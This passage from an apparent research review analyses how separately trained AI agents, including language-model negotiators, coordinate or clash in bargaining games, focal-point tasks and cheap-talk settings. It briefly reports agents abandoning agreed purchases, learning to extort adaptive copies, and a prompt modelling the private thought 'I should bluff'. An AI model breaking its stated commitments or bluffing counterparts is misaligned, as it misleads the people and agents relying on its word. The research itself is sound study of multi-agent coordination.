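- the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid. A player earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, so they cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems:

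- the repeated choice between B and S;
- a modified Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, while a "disagreement coin" is available only to the player of the same colour. Always collecting cooperation coins maximises total gain but benefits one player more. A norm that penalises inequality lets the other player take a disagreement coin from time to time.

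### What happened when the agents met

To compare such different games, Stastny and colleagues calculated a normalised score. For a welfare function w, it is

(w(result) − w(failure)) / (w(best) − w(failure)).

They calculated this for each norm used in the game and kept the highest value. A pair therefore scores 1 if it fully satisfies either norm and 0 if it gains nothing over failure. In the social dilemmas, agents from separate runs generally cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores were slightly lower in cross-play than in self-play when both agents followed the same norm, and much lower when they followed different norms.

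The score measures lost value, so it doesn't reveal how often the agents failed to agree. But the 2021 draft gives average payoffs for the B-or-S game, which are enough to work this out. If the players match on B in a share b of rounds and on S in a share s, player 1 averages 4b + 2s and player 2 averages b + 2s. LOLA agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play, so b and s were both about 0.45. In cross-play they averaged 1.30 and 0.70, so b was 0.20 and s was 0.25. The same calculation for the tit-for-tat agents gives the other rows:

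| Agents | Mismatches in self-play | Mismatches in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 10% | 55% |
| Tit-for-tat, both total gain | Under 1% | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequality-averse | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat, different norms | – | 100% |

Each LOLA agent had mostly learned to coordinate with its own training partner, but pairs in different runs settled on different outcomes. Re-pairing the agents' recorded choices would have predicted most of the failures between agents from different runs. In self-play, matches on B were about as common as matches on S. If half the agents always chose B and half always chose S, random pairs would mismatch 50 per cent of the time, close to the 55 per cent observed. This comparison is only rough, because agents in some runs also learned to alternate between B and S.

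Some same-norm results may look better than a developer should expect. Training for total gain in the B-or-S game sometimes produced agents that settled on the equal outcome, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. Two developers who chose the same norm without checking what their agents had learned could still end up with incompatible agents. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA almost always learned something close to the worst-off norm. The researchers grouped the runs that leaned slightly towards total gain separately, so it isn't surprising that pairing the two groups caused little extra failure.

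Different norms also don't always clash. When tit-for-tat agents with different norms played the modified Coin Game, they scored 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.52 represents neither case. The rules of the game suggest why the scores differ. If the player who benefits less follows the inequality-averse norm, it takes disagreement coins, and a partner whose norm is to maximize total gain treats this as defection and punishes it. With the norms reversed, the player who benefits less never takes a disagreement coin, although its partner would tolerate it, so there is nothing to punish.

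### Agents that can change norms

A tit-for-tat agent with a single norm can't resolve this kind of conflict. In the B-or-S game, it doesn't classify the other player's choice as defection, since neither player gains from a mismatch, but it has no other strategy to switch to. In the modified Coin Game, it misclassifies play that follows a different fairness norm as cheating.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave agents a list of acceptable norms instead of just one. They call such agents norm-adaptive, and theirs work as follows:

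1. The agent starts with one norm from its list, which it can choose at random or by preference.
2. If the other player seems to be following a different norm, the agent draws again from its list.
3. If the other player is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

An agent that checks for a different norm before punishing avoids treating a sincere disagreement as exploitation. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no norm in common. In the modified Coin Game, letting one agent use both norms raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and letting both do so gave a score of 0.91.

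This method needs time to work. Suppose two agents both accept the same two norms, and each draws one at random after every mismatch. Each try has an even chance of a match, so only about 3 per cent of pairs would still be mismatched after five tries. With only one try before a deadline, half would fail. A longer list of accepted norms makes overlap more likely but random matching slower. Stastny and colleagues suggest favouring norms that the other agent is likely to follow in the draw.

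### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts either norm will end up following whichever one its opponent insists on. The 2021 draft illustrates the problem with a protocol for the B-or-S game. Before playing, both agents announce which norms they accept, and the protocol picks one at random from those on both lists. If there is no overlap, each falls back on the norm it prefers. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

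| | Player 2 accepts only the inequality-averse norm | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only total gain** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents are flexible, they never fail to agree, but each could do better by insisting on its favourite norm. Player 1 would get 4 instead of 3, and player 2 would get 2 instead of 1.5. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each insists a third of the time, so they fail to agree in one encounter out of nine. This problem would not arise under the same protocol if both players liked the two outcomes equally, because neither would gain by insisting.

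Stastny and colleagues also show that making agents unexploitable limits how well they can do when their norms differ. Suppose each agent follows the norm that favours its own side, and neither lets an opponent gain by departing from that norm. Player 2's agent never lets player 1 average a payoff above 2, since player 1 could otherwise profit by abandoning the equal outcome. For the same reason, player 1's agent never lets player 2 average above 1. If all rounds count equally, the two agents can stay within those limits only by mismatching in at least a third of the rounds, and they can do better only if at least one of them becomes exploitable.

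Harsh punishments can make the result far worse than this limit. Player 1 punishes most harshly by always choosing B, and player 2 by always choosing S. If both agents respond to a violation of their norms by punishing forever, they mismatch in every later round and get nothing.

### What later experiments have added

Stastny and colleagues' agents played small games, knew each other's rewards exactly, and chose from norms that the researchers had picked by hand. Real purchasing agents wouldn't know each other's rewards, and could disagree about the facts as well as fairness. Later experiments have relaxed some of these limits, but none appears to have repeated the test with rival norms in a more realistic negotiation.

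In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that agents can also clash with their own copies. They studied LOLA-like learners in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight earns 1 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither does. Each learner expects the other to adapt, so both go straight and crash. The researchers fixed this by letting the learner try three objectives over many episodes: its own reward, the worst-off player's reward and equality. It learned to be selfish against ordinary learners but not against learners like itself. This eases the trade-off for agents that can practise repeatedly against the same opponent, but it doesn't help an agent that meets a stranger once.

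Levi and colleagues also found a game in which an agent does worse by choosing the selfish objective, whatever the other agent chooses. In the Tandem Game, an agent facing a selfish opponent loses 30 if it is also selfish and about 11 if it chooses equality. Against an opponent that chooses equality, it loses about 6 if it is selfish and nothing if it also chooses equality. Whether flexibility conflicts with self-interest therefore depends on the payoffs. But they know of no single welfare function that works well in every game, so agents with different objectives may still have to deal with each other.

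Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, tested agents from ten training runs per method in a negotiation over items. They made the agents' values public and changed the rules so that every negotiation pays something. An agent that values an item at v and asks for p units, while the other asks for q, gets

p × v / max(5, p + q).

If both agents ask for the maximum of 5, each gets half the item's value. Overclaiming can therefore waste value by giving part of an item to the agent that values it less. It can't cause an impasse, so the experiment can't measure how often one would occur.

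Agents may not need a hand-written list of norms to become adaptive. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a wide variety of opponents without telling them which opponent they faced. The agents learned to infer their opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game of 100 rounds. This adaptability made them exploitable, as Stastny and colleagues' trade-off would suggest, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it. When two extorting agents trained against each other, the pressure each put on the other led both to cooperate. These results come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In the B-or-S game, the same pressure might leave each agent holding out for the outcome it prefers.

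Adapting to a partner is also a different skill from trying to change it. The agents in *ConventionPlay* (2026) sometimes depart from a partner's convention to see whether the partner will switch to a better one. In collaborative tasks, they gained 10 to 50 per cent over other methods with adaptive partners and lost at most 5 per cent with partners that never changed. The loss could be larger in bargaining, where each side may consider a different convention better and both may wait for the other to switch.

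Researchers already have some of what they need for a broader test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent games, includes a version of Bach or Stravinsky, the game behind the B-or-S example, with unfamiliar partners that always insist on one option or alternate between the two. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) has language models play a board game with rival efficient equilibria. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) is closer to the purchasing agents' problem because its players repeatedly divide a fixed sum, each adjusting its demand to what it expects the other to ask for. Adding separately trained agents with different fairness norms to that game would show whether they converge before too many deals fail, and which side concedes more.

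## Language models' demands and focal points without communication

Stastny and colleagues' agents each learned to coordinate with one training partner, but often failed to coordinate with new partners. Companies also train their language models separately, but largely on the same kinds of text, so models from different companies may still treat the same split as the obvious one. Experiments without communication test this directly, because each player can rely only on its prediction of the other's choice.

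### What models ask for in the demand game

In Affonso's demand game over 100 tokens, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent on average. OpenAI's newest models demanded more, but Affonso doesn't report how much more. The supplement lists a cooperation rate for each of the 25 models but no average demand, so readers have to calculate a particular model's average from the published game records.

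Demands this low suggest few clashes and a lot of waste. Two agents that always ask for 32 never clash but leave 36 tokens unclaimed, and two that always ask for 41 leave 18. Caution is a more likely reason for the low demands than generosity. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered the other player 40 to 50 per cent, so they tried to keep 50 to 60 per cent. A model that thought it deserved only 36 would have offered more. If the low demands come from caution, they may not last, because an agent that learns its opponent is cautious has a reason to ask for more.

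Affonso did not report how often two agents' demands added up to more than 100 tokens, and the rate can't be worked out from their average demands. If both agents averaged 32 tokens, the bottom of the cross-play range, their demands could clash in anywhere from none to almost 64 per cent of rounds, depending on how the demands varied. If both averaged 51, the top of the range, they could clash in anywhere from 2 per cent of rounds to all of them.

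Affonso's other measure, the standard deviation of demands, doesn't determine how often two agents clash, even combined with the average. Suppose one agent asks for 60 and the other for 40, and they swap every round. Each has an average demand of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and they never clash. If both instead ask for 60 in odd rounds and 40 in even rounds, the averages and standard deviations are the same, but the agents clash in half the rounds.

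The averages also mix a model's opening demands with its later reactions over ten rounds. Affonso planned 54,560 trials with the 16 models in cross-play, at five per pairing, but the supplement's counts add up to 47,969, so some pairings may have had fewer. The other nine models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each, so the data don't show how often two of these stronger models would make incompatible demands.

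Affonso also argues that a model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma does not predict how much it demands in bargaining. Affonso claims that a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time demands no less than others, and that the cross-play averages stay between 0.32 and 0.51 whatever the cooperation rate. But the models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time were all among the nine left out of cross-play. The most cooperative model in cross-play, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rate of 57 per cent. Cooperation and demands may be linked, since Anthropic's models include the most cooperative ones and demand little, while OpenAI's newest models include the least cooperative ones and demand more. Affonso reports no correlation that would settle the question. Testers should still measure demands directly, because they can't calculate them from a cooperation score using the published figures.

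### Choosing the same answer as a stranger

If two models share a focal point, they should be able to pick the same answer from a list without talking. Aharon and colleagues tested this with 28 multiple-choice questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner picked, or coordinate with a partner. The researchers asked each model every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

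If n players answer and n(s) of them choose option s, their coordination index (the probability that two randomly chosen answers match) is

CI = Σ n(s) × (n(s) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)), summed over the options.

Aharon and colleagues multiply the probability that two players choose the same option by the number of options. This gives a normalised index, which is about 1 if everyone chooses at random. With five options, the maximum is 5, and a score of 2.5 means that two players match half the time.

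Models scored higher than people when the instruction was simply to pick an option, because people followed their own tastes and chose many different ones. People caught up when they tried to coordinate. Aharon and colleagues report that a pool of seven open-weight models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones.

Some Nottingham questions show why. One offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. When people tried to coordinate, most chose money, and two of them would match 87 per cent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched 54 per cent of the time, slightly less than when they were told just to pick. Another question offered 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime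 number. Being prime makes 1979 stand out, but choosing it helps only if the other player also notices that it is prime.

Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. On the question about years, GPT-oss-120B at the high level often chose 1978 after a prompt about Nottingham's culture, because the local football club won the league that year. Reasoning for longer can turn up more grounds for choosing each option, which makes it harder to predict which one another player will choose.

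Telling the models to answer as someone from the relevant city was the most effective prompt. The table gives normalised scores under the instruction to coordinate. The Llama column pools three 70-billion-parameter models, and the Qwen column pools two 72-billion-parameter models.

| Questions and prompt | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, culture | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
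| Nottingham, plain | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, culture | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models given the culture prompt nearly always chose Saturday night from a list of five times of the week. The prompt gave them a common way to decide which features of the list mattered. A prompt about local business customs might do the same for purchasing agents, but only if both companies used it and both models had learned the same customs.

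Aharon and colleagues also found that models coordinated much better when all the players came from one family. They describe people as ahead in Nottingham when the task was to guess or coordinate, but their table puts the Llama family ahead of people on both. Part of the gain from using one family comes from how they pooled the answers. About six in seven random pairs from a pool of seven models contain two different models, compared with about two in three from a pool of three Llama models. So the score would rise even if two different Llama models matched no more often than a Llama and a Qwen, as long as each model usually matched its own copy.

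More capable models may coordinate better, at least with their own copies. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models in two-player games without communication, and two of them, both frontier models, consistently earned more than the Nash equilibrium payoff. Most open-weight models made only partial gains, which varied sharply from game to game. But every model was told that it faced its own copy, so the result doesn't show how well the two frontier models would coordinate with each other.

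Models from different companies can give the same answers to simple questions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that when 105 models from more than 20 laboratories were asked to name any tree, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". Two random answers would therefore match at least 90 per cent of the time. When the models were told to pick any word at all, 46 per cent of answers were "serendipity". The major laboratories' models agreed at least as much as the rest, and the models that most often gave the common answer were heavily trained assistants. Such models could also share "half each" as the obvious split, but a negotiation can involve a conflict of interest and evidence for an unequal split, while naming a tree involves neither.

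### From matching a copy to matching another model

The same approach works for two different models. If model A chooses option s with probability pA(s) and model B chooses it with probability pB(s), and they choose independently, they match with probability

Σ pA(s) × pB(s), summed over the options.

Suppose there are two options, and model A picks the first 90 per cent of the time while model B picks it 10 per cent of the time. Two copies of A match 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and so do two copies of B. But A and B match only 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9).

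More generally, the cross-play score equals the average of the two self-play scores minus a loss, which is half the sum of the squared differences between pA(s) and pB(s). In the example, both differences are 0.8 in size, so the loss is 0.64 and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.18. The loss is zero only if pA(s) equals pB(s) for every option s. A cross-play score can therefore never exceed the average of the self-play scores, but it can fall to zero.

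People and models came close to such a mismatch on a question about five places. People mostly chose Florida. When Aharon and colleagues prompted models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Under the instruction to coordinate, people and models had nearly equal scores (2.88 and 2.86), but a person who chose Florida would not have matched a model that chose Ontario.

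Aharon and colleagues also combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. With the instruction to coordinate and a plain prompt, the combined pool scored 0.87 lower than people alone on the Nottingham questions and 0.54 lower on the Amsterdam ones. If half the pool's answers came from people and half from the model, half of its random pairs would match a person with the model. Even if the model's answers were completely scattered, those mixed pairs could have scored only about 1.0 in Nottingham and 1.2 in Amsterdam, little better than choosing at random. With the culture prompt, the gaps shrank to 0.49 and 0.09.

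In bargaining, the two sides have to match on a split rather than a number. Suppose that in the purchasing agents' dispute, model A follows "share by contribution" 90 per cent of the time and "share equally" otherwise, while model B does the reverse.

| Larger buyer's agent | Smaller buyer's agent | Same split | Incompatible demands | Money left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 82% | 9% | 9% |
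| B | B | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| A | B | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| B | A | 18% | 1% | 81% |

The coordination index is the same in both cross-play rows, although the agents almost always clash in one and almost never do in the other. A tester can use the index to find pairs of models that favour different splits, but needs the demands for each role to tell whether the models clash or leave money unclaimed.

Consistency can even do harm when two copies of a model meet. It helps them name the same meeting place, but if both ask for more than half of what they are dividing, their demands are incompatible. *Do Language Models Mix?* studies a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. In equilibrium, one of the players should choose each action half the time, so two copies in that role would make the same choice about half the time. When models reasoned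 without a tool for generating random choices, copies given the same prompt made the same choice in at least 83 per cent of cases, except for Gemini in one version of the game.

### The Bargaining Table

Aharon and colleagues' second experiment is closer to a negotiation. In the Bargaining Table, a blue player and an orange player each have a square on a 9 × 9 board, which also holds several disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets the disk's full value. If they disagree, each player loses 20 per cent of the disk's value, whether both claimed it or each tried to give it to the other.

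The payoffs do not determine who should get a disk. If both players randomise in equilibrium, each claims it with probability 6/7, they disagree about three-quarters of the time and each loses slightly on average. They can avoid this if both use the positions on the board and assign each disk to whoever is closer. On one of the boards, this rule also produces an equal split, with disks worth 6 for each player, so a player who cares about distance and one who cares about equality can both accept the same division.

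The recorded choices used for the human side came from students in a 2020 study by Dor Mizrahi and colleagues. The table gives total payoffs over ten boards for several kinds of blue player.

| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Both claimed | Neither claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 20% | 17% |
| Closest-player rule | Person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 15% | 11% |
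| GPT-oss | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 17% | 13% |
| Claims everything | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 53% | 0% |
| Claims everything | Claims everything | −20.8 | −20.8 | 100% | 0% |

The last two columns are approximate shares of the disks' value, calculated from the payoffs. Two players who both claim everything each lose a fifth of their claim, which is 20.8, so the disks must be worth 104 in total. Orange loses 11.1 to a player who claims everything. This is also a fifth of the claim, so people in that role claimed about 55.

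GPT-oss did better with people than people did with each other, but slightly worse than a rule that assigned each disk to the closer player. Disks that GPT-oss and its human partner both claimed made up 17 per cent of the total value, and disks that each offered to the other made up 13 per cent, so excessive politeness caused almost as much disagreement as greed. The two problems call for different remedies, but a tester who recorded only the lost payoff could not tell them apart.

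A model's own payoff can also fail to reflect the harm it does to its opponent. With the plain prompt, GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 as the blue player, but their human opponents averaged 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one. The smaller model disagreed with people over about 39 per cent of the disks' value, compared with 30 per cent for the larger model. Raising the reasoning level did not improve the payoffs.

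The player that claimed everything earned more than GPT-oss because the recorded students could not retaliate or learn. They had already given up almost half the value, so a greedy opponent could take all of that half while incurring only a small penalty on the rest. A developer who tuned an agent against these records would therefore have a reason to make it greedy, even though two greedy agents would both lose. When the prompt told GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff, it did not find this strategy and earned 27.3, slightly less than with the plain prompt.

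Losing a disk is a milder failure than losing a whole deal, because the players still collect the disks they agree on. Giving way is also riskier than in the Nash demand game, because a player who declines a disk pays a penalty if the other declines it too. The results therefore can't be read directly as an impasse rate. Aharon and colleagues also tested Llama and Qwen models on the Bargaining Table. With the plain prompt, these models were less cooperative than GPT-oss and earned slightly more for themselves. The researchers did not report results for different models playing each other, but they could estimate those results by pairing the models' choices on the same boards.

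### Unequal claims remain largely untested

Models should disagree most when there is a good argument for an unequal split, but the newer studies address that situation only indirectly. No published experiment appears to measure how often different models make incompatible demands in a one-shot game where the two sides contribute different amounts or value the deal differently.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) includes a one-shot demand game over a prize of 20, but changes the usual rule for incompatible demands. If the demands total more than 20, the player who asked for less still gets 80 per cent of that demand. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 does best to ask for 19, which yields 15.2. One who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The game is designed to reveal how many such steps a model takes. But the rule leaves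 only three equilibria in whole numbers (9–11, 10–10 and 11–9). A 60–40 split, or 12–8, is no longer stable, because the player left with 8 would do better to undercut the demand for 12 by asking for 11. The game therefore can't show whether two models would insist on different fairness norms.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares what models and people judge fair in the same allocation problems. Each model judges as one of the recipients, whereas most earlier studies cast the model as an outside planner. A recipient's position is closer to a negotiator's, but an agent's demand may still differ from what it considers fair. It may ask for less to avoid a clash, or for more because it expects the other side to give way.

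Models seem to favour equal splits even when the two sides need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects negotiated over shared resources, and both requested the same quantity in 12.5 per cent of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, a better joint outcome was available. The rate of equal splits ranged from 10.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 15.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These agents could talk, so the figures do not show what they would have demanded without communicating.

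*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) suggests that agents' behavior depends on how unequal their valuations are. In a repeated game, two agents acted alike when their valuations differed only slightly. When the difference was large, each did roughly what was best for itself. The change between the two patterns was sudden.

If models also switch suddenly from equal to proportional demands, two models could agree when contributions are nearly equal or very unequal, but clash in between. Suppose the larger buyer's agent asks for a proportional share once its company contributes more than 55 per cent, while the smaller buyer's agent accepts proportionality only once the larger company contributes more than 70 per cent. When the larger company contributes 52 per cent, both agents ask for 50. At 80 per cent, they ask for 80 and 20. At 60 per cent, they ask for 60 and 50 and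 lose the deal. If the agents swap roles, they ask for 50 and 40 at 60 per cent and leave 10 unclaimed. A tester would therefore need to vary the contributions in small steps and try each agent in both roles, since testing only equal and very unequal contributions would miss the range where these two agents clash.

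## Talking before demanding: experiments with people and language models

Two agents that follow different norms could avoid a clash if each knew what the other was about to demand. In the purchasing agents' dispute, if each side sent one message before the supplier's offer lapsed, they would learn that their claims of 60 and 50 are incompatible. Such messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding, so an agent can announce one demand and submit another.

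### What an announcement can reveal

If only one side can speak, talk can solve the problem. The larger buyer's agent announces 60, the smaller buyer's agent believes it and asks for 40, and neither can then gain by changing its demand. This is harder when both can speak, because each wants the other to believe its higher demand. An agent that would settle for 50 still gains from announcing 60 if the other side believes it.

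In a simple model, this can make talk useless. Both agents announce their demands at the same moment, with the larger buyer's agent choosing between 60 and 50 and the smaller buyer's between 50 and 40. If the announced demands add up to exactly 100, the agents submit them. Otherwise they ignore the announcements and play their randomised equilibrium, where the larger buyer gets 50 on average and the smaller buyer gets 40. The larger buyer's agent gets 60 if it announces 60 and the other announces 40, and averages 50 in every other case. Announcing 60 therefore never lowers its average payoff, and for the same reason announcing 50 never lowers the smaller buyer's. If both always announce their higher demand, they learn nothing and clash in one encounter out of thirty, as often as without talk.

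Announcements work better when giving way without coordination is risky. Suppose two players must choose the same option to earn anything, and matching pays 3 to the player who prefers that option and 2 to the other. Without talk, they mismatch 52 per cent of the time in the randomised equilibrium and average 1.2 each. A player therefore has a reason to announce the other's favourite, since doing so can secure 2. Under the same announcement rule, each player announces its own favourite about 69 per cent of the time, and the mismatch rate falls to about 30 per cent.

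Selfish agents should therefore gain more from talk when they need to settle on one of several plans than when they divide a fixed sum. The prediction could also be wrong for the fixed sum if speakers dislike breaking their word or listeners trust what they hear.

### When people can talk first

People do better when they can talk, even in the demand game. Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011), in *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, used a version in which one player could opt out and take an outside payoff. They compared the basic game with one in which players could exchange messages before making demands, and another in which they could also propose and accept binding contracts. Chat made outcomes more efficient, with less opting out and fewer demands that left money unclaimed. Contracts improved outcomes further.

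Feltovich and Swierzbinski attribute the two steps to different kinds of uncertainty. Chat reduces uncertainty about coordination, such as which split the players will aim for. Contracts also reduce uncertainty about rationality, such as whether the other player will act sensibly on what they discussed. For example, a promise to ask for 40 helps the players coordinate, but it doesn't guarantee the 40 as a contract would.

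Talk also helps when the bargainers don't know what a deal is worth to each other. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. Both name a price at the same time, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer has a reason to name a price below their valuation, and the seller has a reason to name one above theirs. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the trading price is halfway between the two named prices, then in a well-known equilibrium they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. They miss 44 per cent of the trades that would benefit both, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

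For example, a buyer with a valuation of 70 would offer 55, a seller with a valuation of 50 would ask for about 58, and they would fail to trade. If they talk first and both agree to name 60, the trade goes through. Valley and colleagues found that people who could talk, especially face to face, did better than the equilibrium allows by coordinating in this way on a single price that reflected both valuations. In a similar game, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication. They also report that communication helps people do better than economic theory predicts, and they examine disclosure and reciprocity between the two sides as possible reasons.

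The best evidence from a real market comes from eBay's German site, where buyers can offer less than the asking price and sellers can make counteroffers. Until May 2016, the two sides could exchange only numbers. The site then let them attach a message of up to 250 characters, but only if the buyer was using the desktop site rather than the mobile app. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in outcomes among desktop buyers with the change among mobile buyers, using records of 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks before the site allowed messages and the four weeks after.

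Only about 6 per cent of desktop negotiations included a message. In those, the two sides were 8 percentage points more likely to make a deal than without messages, which cut the rate of failure by 14 per cent. This estimate depends on a small difference between desktop and mobile, because adding 8 points to 6 per cent of desktop negotiations raises the overall desktop success rate by only about half a point. The estimate also applies to people who chose to write, and agents that always write something may gain less.

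Backus and colleagues remark that very little of the talk resembled a meaningful exchange of information. Yet the benefit of talking grew over the first four weeks, as frequent sellers' messages became more alike. Messages like those of experienced sellers were also more likely to succeed. An explanation based on costs seemed to help, while gushing messages could backfire. People therefore seem to learn how to talk in a particular market. An agent that starts every negotiation with no memory of earlier ones would not benefit from such learning unless its developer put the lessons into its prompt.

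Talk can also make agreement less likely. Backus and colleagues cite an experiment by Ert and others in which the two sides' incentives conflicted, as they do when a seller may be hiding a defect. Communication made people sceptical and caused more negotiations to fail. Roth and Murnighan's bargainers could also exchange messages, and as many as a third of them failed to agree when one player made a true claim about the prizes that the other could not check.

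### Language models buying from a shared pool

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins tested talk between language models. Two agents buy from the same pool of three resources, such as ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold. Each has a budget of 18 and three private projects that turn particular mixes of resources into points. Each round has two stages:

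1. The agents take turns sending messages, up to five each. They also have a private scratchpad for reasoning.
2. Each agent submits its purchases without seeing the other's. If their combined demand for any resource exceeds the supply, both get nothing for that round.

After each round, the agents see what the other bought but not how many points it earned. They play four rounds, each prompted to maximise its own total. Yao and colleagues ran 720 games (2,880 rounds) with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash), pairing each agent with one from the same model or a different one. The projects stayed the same throughout some games and changed every round in others. The researchers also varied whether both agents remembered earlier rounds or one started each round with no memory of them, as if it were a new partner.

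The level of conflict is the ratio of the best joint score to the sum of what the two agents could earn if each had the pool to itself. A ratio of 1.0 means that both can get their best result at once, and the other levels are about 0.8 and 0.5. In one scenario with strong conflict, each agent's best project needs three stone per run, and each run is worth 9 points. Alone, either agent could complete three runs and earn 27 points. If both try this, they ask for 18 stone when there are only ten, and both get nothing.

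The best joint score in that scenario is 29, but to reach it, one agent must take nine stone and earn 27 while the other earns 2 from leftover resources. If they split the stone six and three, they earn 18 and 9. This division is much more even and the total is only 2 points lower, but the round counts as suboptimal. The share of rounds that reach the best joint score is therefore a harsh measure of negotiating skill under strong conflict. The agents could reach 29 every round and still share the gains by taking turns as the higher earner, but in games where the projects stayed the same, they alternated through all four rounds only 2.2 per cent of the time.

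Combined demand exceeded supply in 15.7 per cent of all rounds. To measure the effect of talk, Yao and colleagues also had each model play a copy of itself without messages. The table gives the share of rounds that failed because the purchases were incompatible.

| Conflict between goals | All pairings, with talk | Same model, with talk | Same model, no talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.5) | 24.7% | 30.5% | 78.2% |
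| Moderate (0.8) | 15.3% | 18.8% | 67.0% |
| None (1.0) | 6.9% | 8.8% | 38.5% |

The last two columns give the fair comparison, because the runs without talk never paired different models. Under strong conflict, talk cut failures from about 78 to about 30 per cent of rounds. The baseline has only 32 rounds for each combination of model, conflict level and memory setting, or 192 under strong conflict, and rounds from the same game are not independent. But even if each four-round game counted as one observation, the margin of error would be about 12 points, far less than the 48-point drop. The baseline is too small, however, to rank the models by how much they gained from talk.

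Without talk, more than a third of rounds failed even when the agents' goals were fully compatible. An agent may have several equally good plans, only some of which fit the other's choice, so the agents face a matching problem as well as a conflict. Talk should help most with matching, so the results may overstate how much it would help two agents that only have to divide a sum of money.

Nearly all of the benefit came from avoiding failed rounds. Under strong conflict, talk raised the average joint score from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent of the best possible. Dividing each figure by the share of rounds that didn't fail gives the average score when the agents' purchases were compatible, which rose only from about 83 per cent without talk to 91 per cent with it.

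The agents also recovered quickly from failures. After a failed round, they almost never repeated the same pair of purchases, and they earned points in 83.3 per cent of the rounds that followed a failure. Companies negotiating a single order before a deadline would have no later round in which to recover.

### Why talk leaves some clashes

Before the games, Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios in which every model, working alone with full information, found the best joint plan on its first attempt. The remaining failures therefore arose mainly in the interaction between the agents.

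In one round, an agent needed one stone and five wood for each run of its best project. It proposed taking two stone and eight wood, which left eight stone and two wood for the other agent. The other agent accepted and submitted those amounts. The first agent then recalculated its purchase, noticed that ten wood would allow a second run, and asked for ten. In its private reasoning, it recalled roughly how much stone the two had discussed, but not its own offer on wood. Together they had asked for twelve wood when there were only ten, so both earned nothing. If the first agent had kept to its proposal, each would have earned 9 points.

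To find out how common such cases were, the researchers had language models label every round. The models gave the label "agreement abandonment" to 41.7 per cent of failed rounds and 7.4 per cent of rounds that reached the joint best. The published totals imply that about 38 per cent of rounds with the label failed, compared with 11 per cent of those without it.

The label covers both broken agreements and one-sided statements that the other agent might rely on, such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone". People also labelled 40 of the rounds, and their agreement with the labelling model was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model could see how each round ended, so it may have been more likely to report a broken promise when a round had failed. The agents' instructions may also have encouraged some false promises, because the sample reply in their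 prompt included the private thought "I should bluff."

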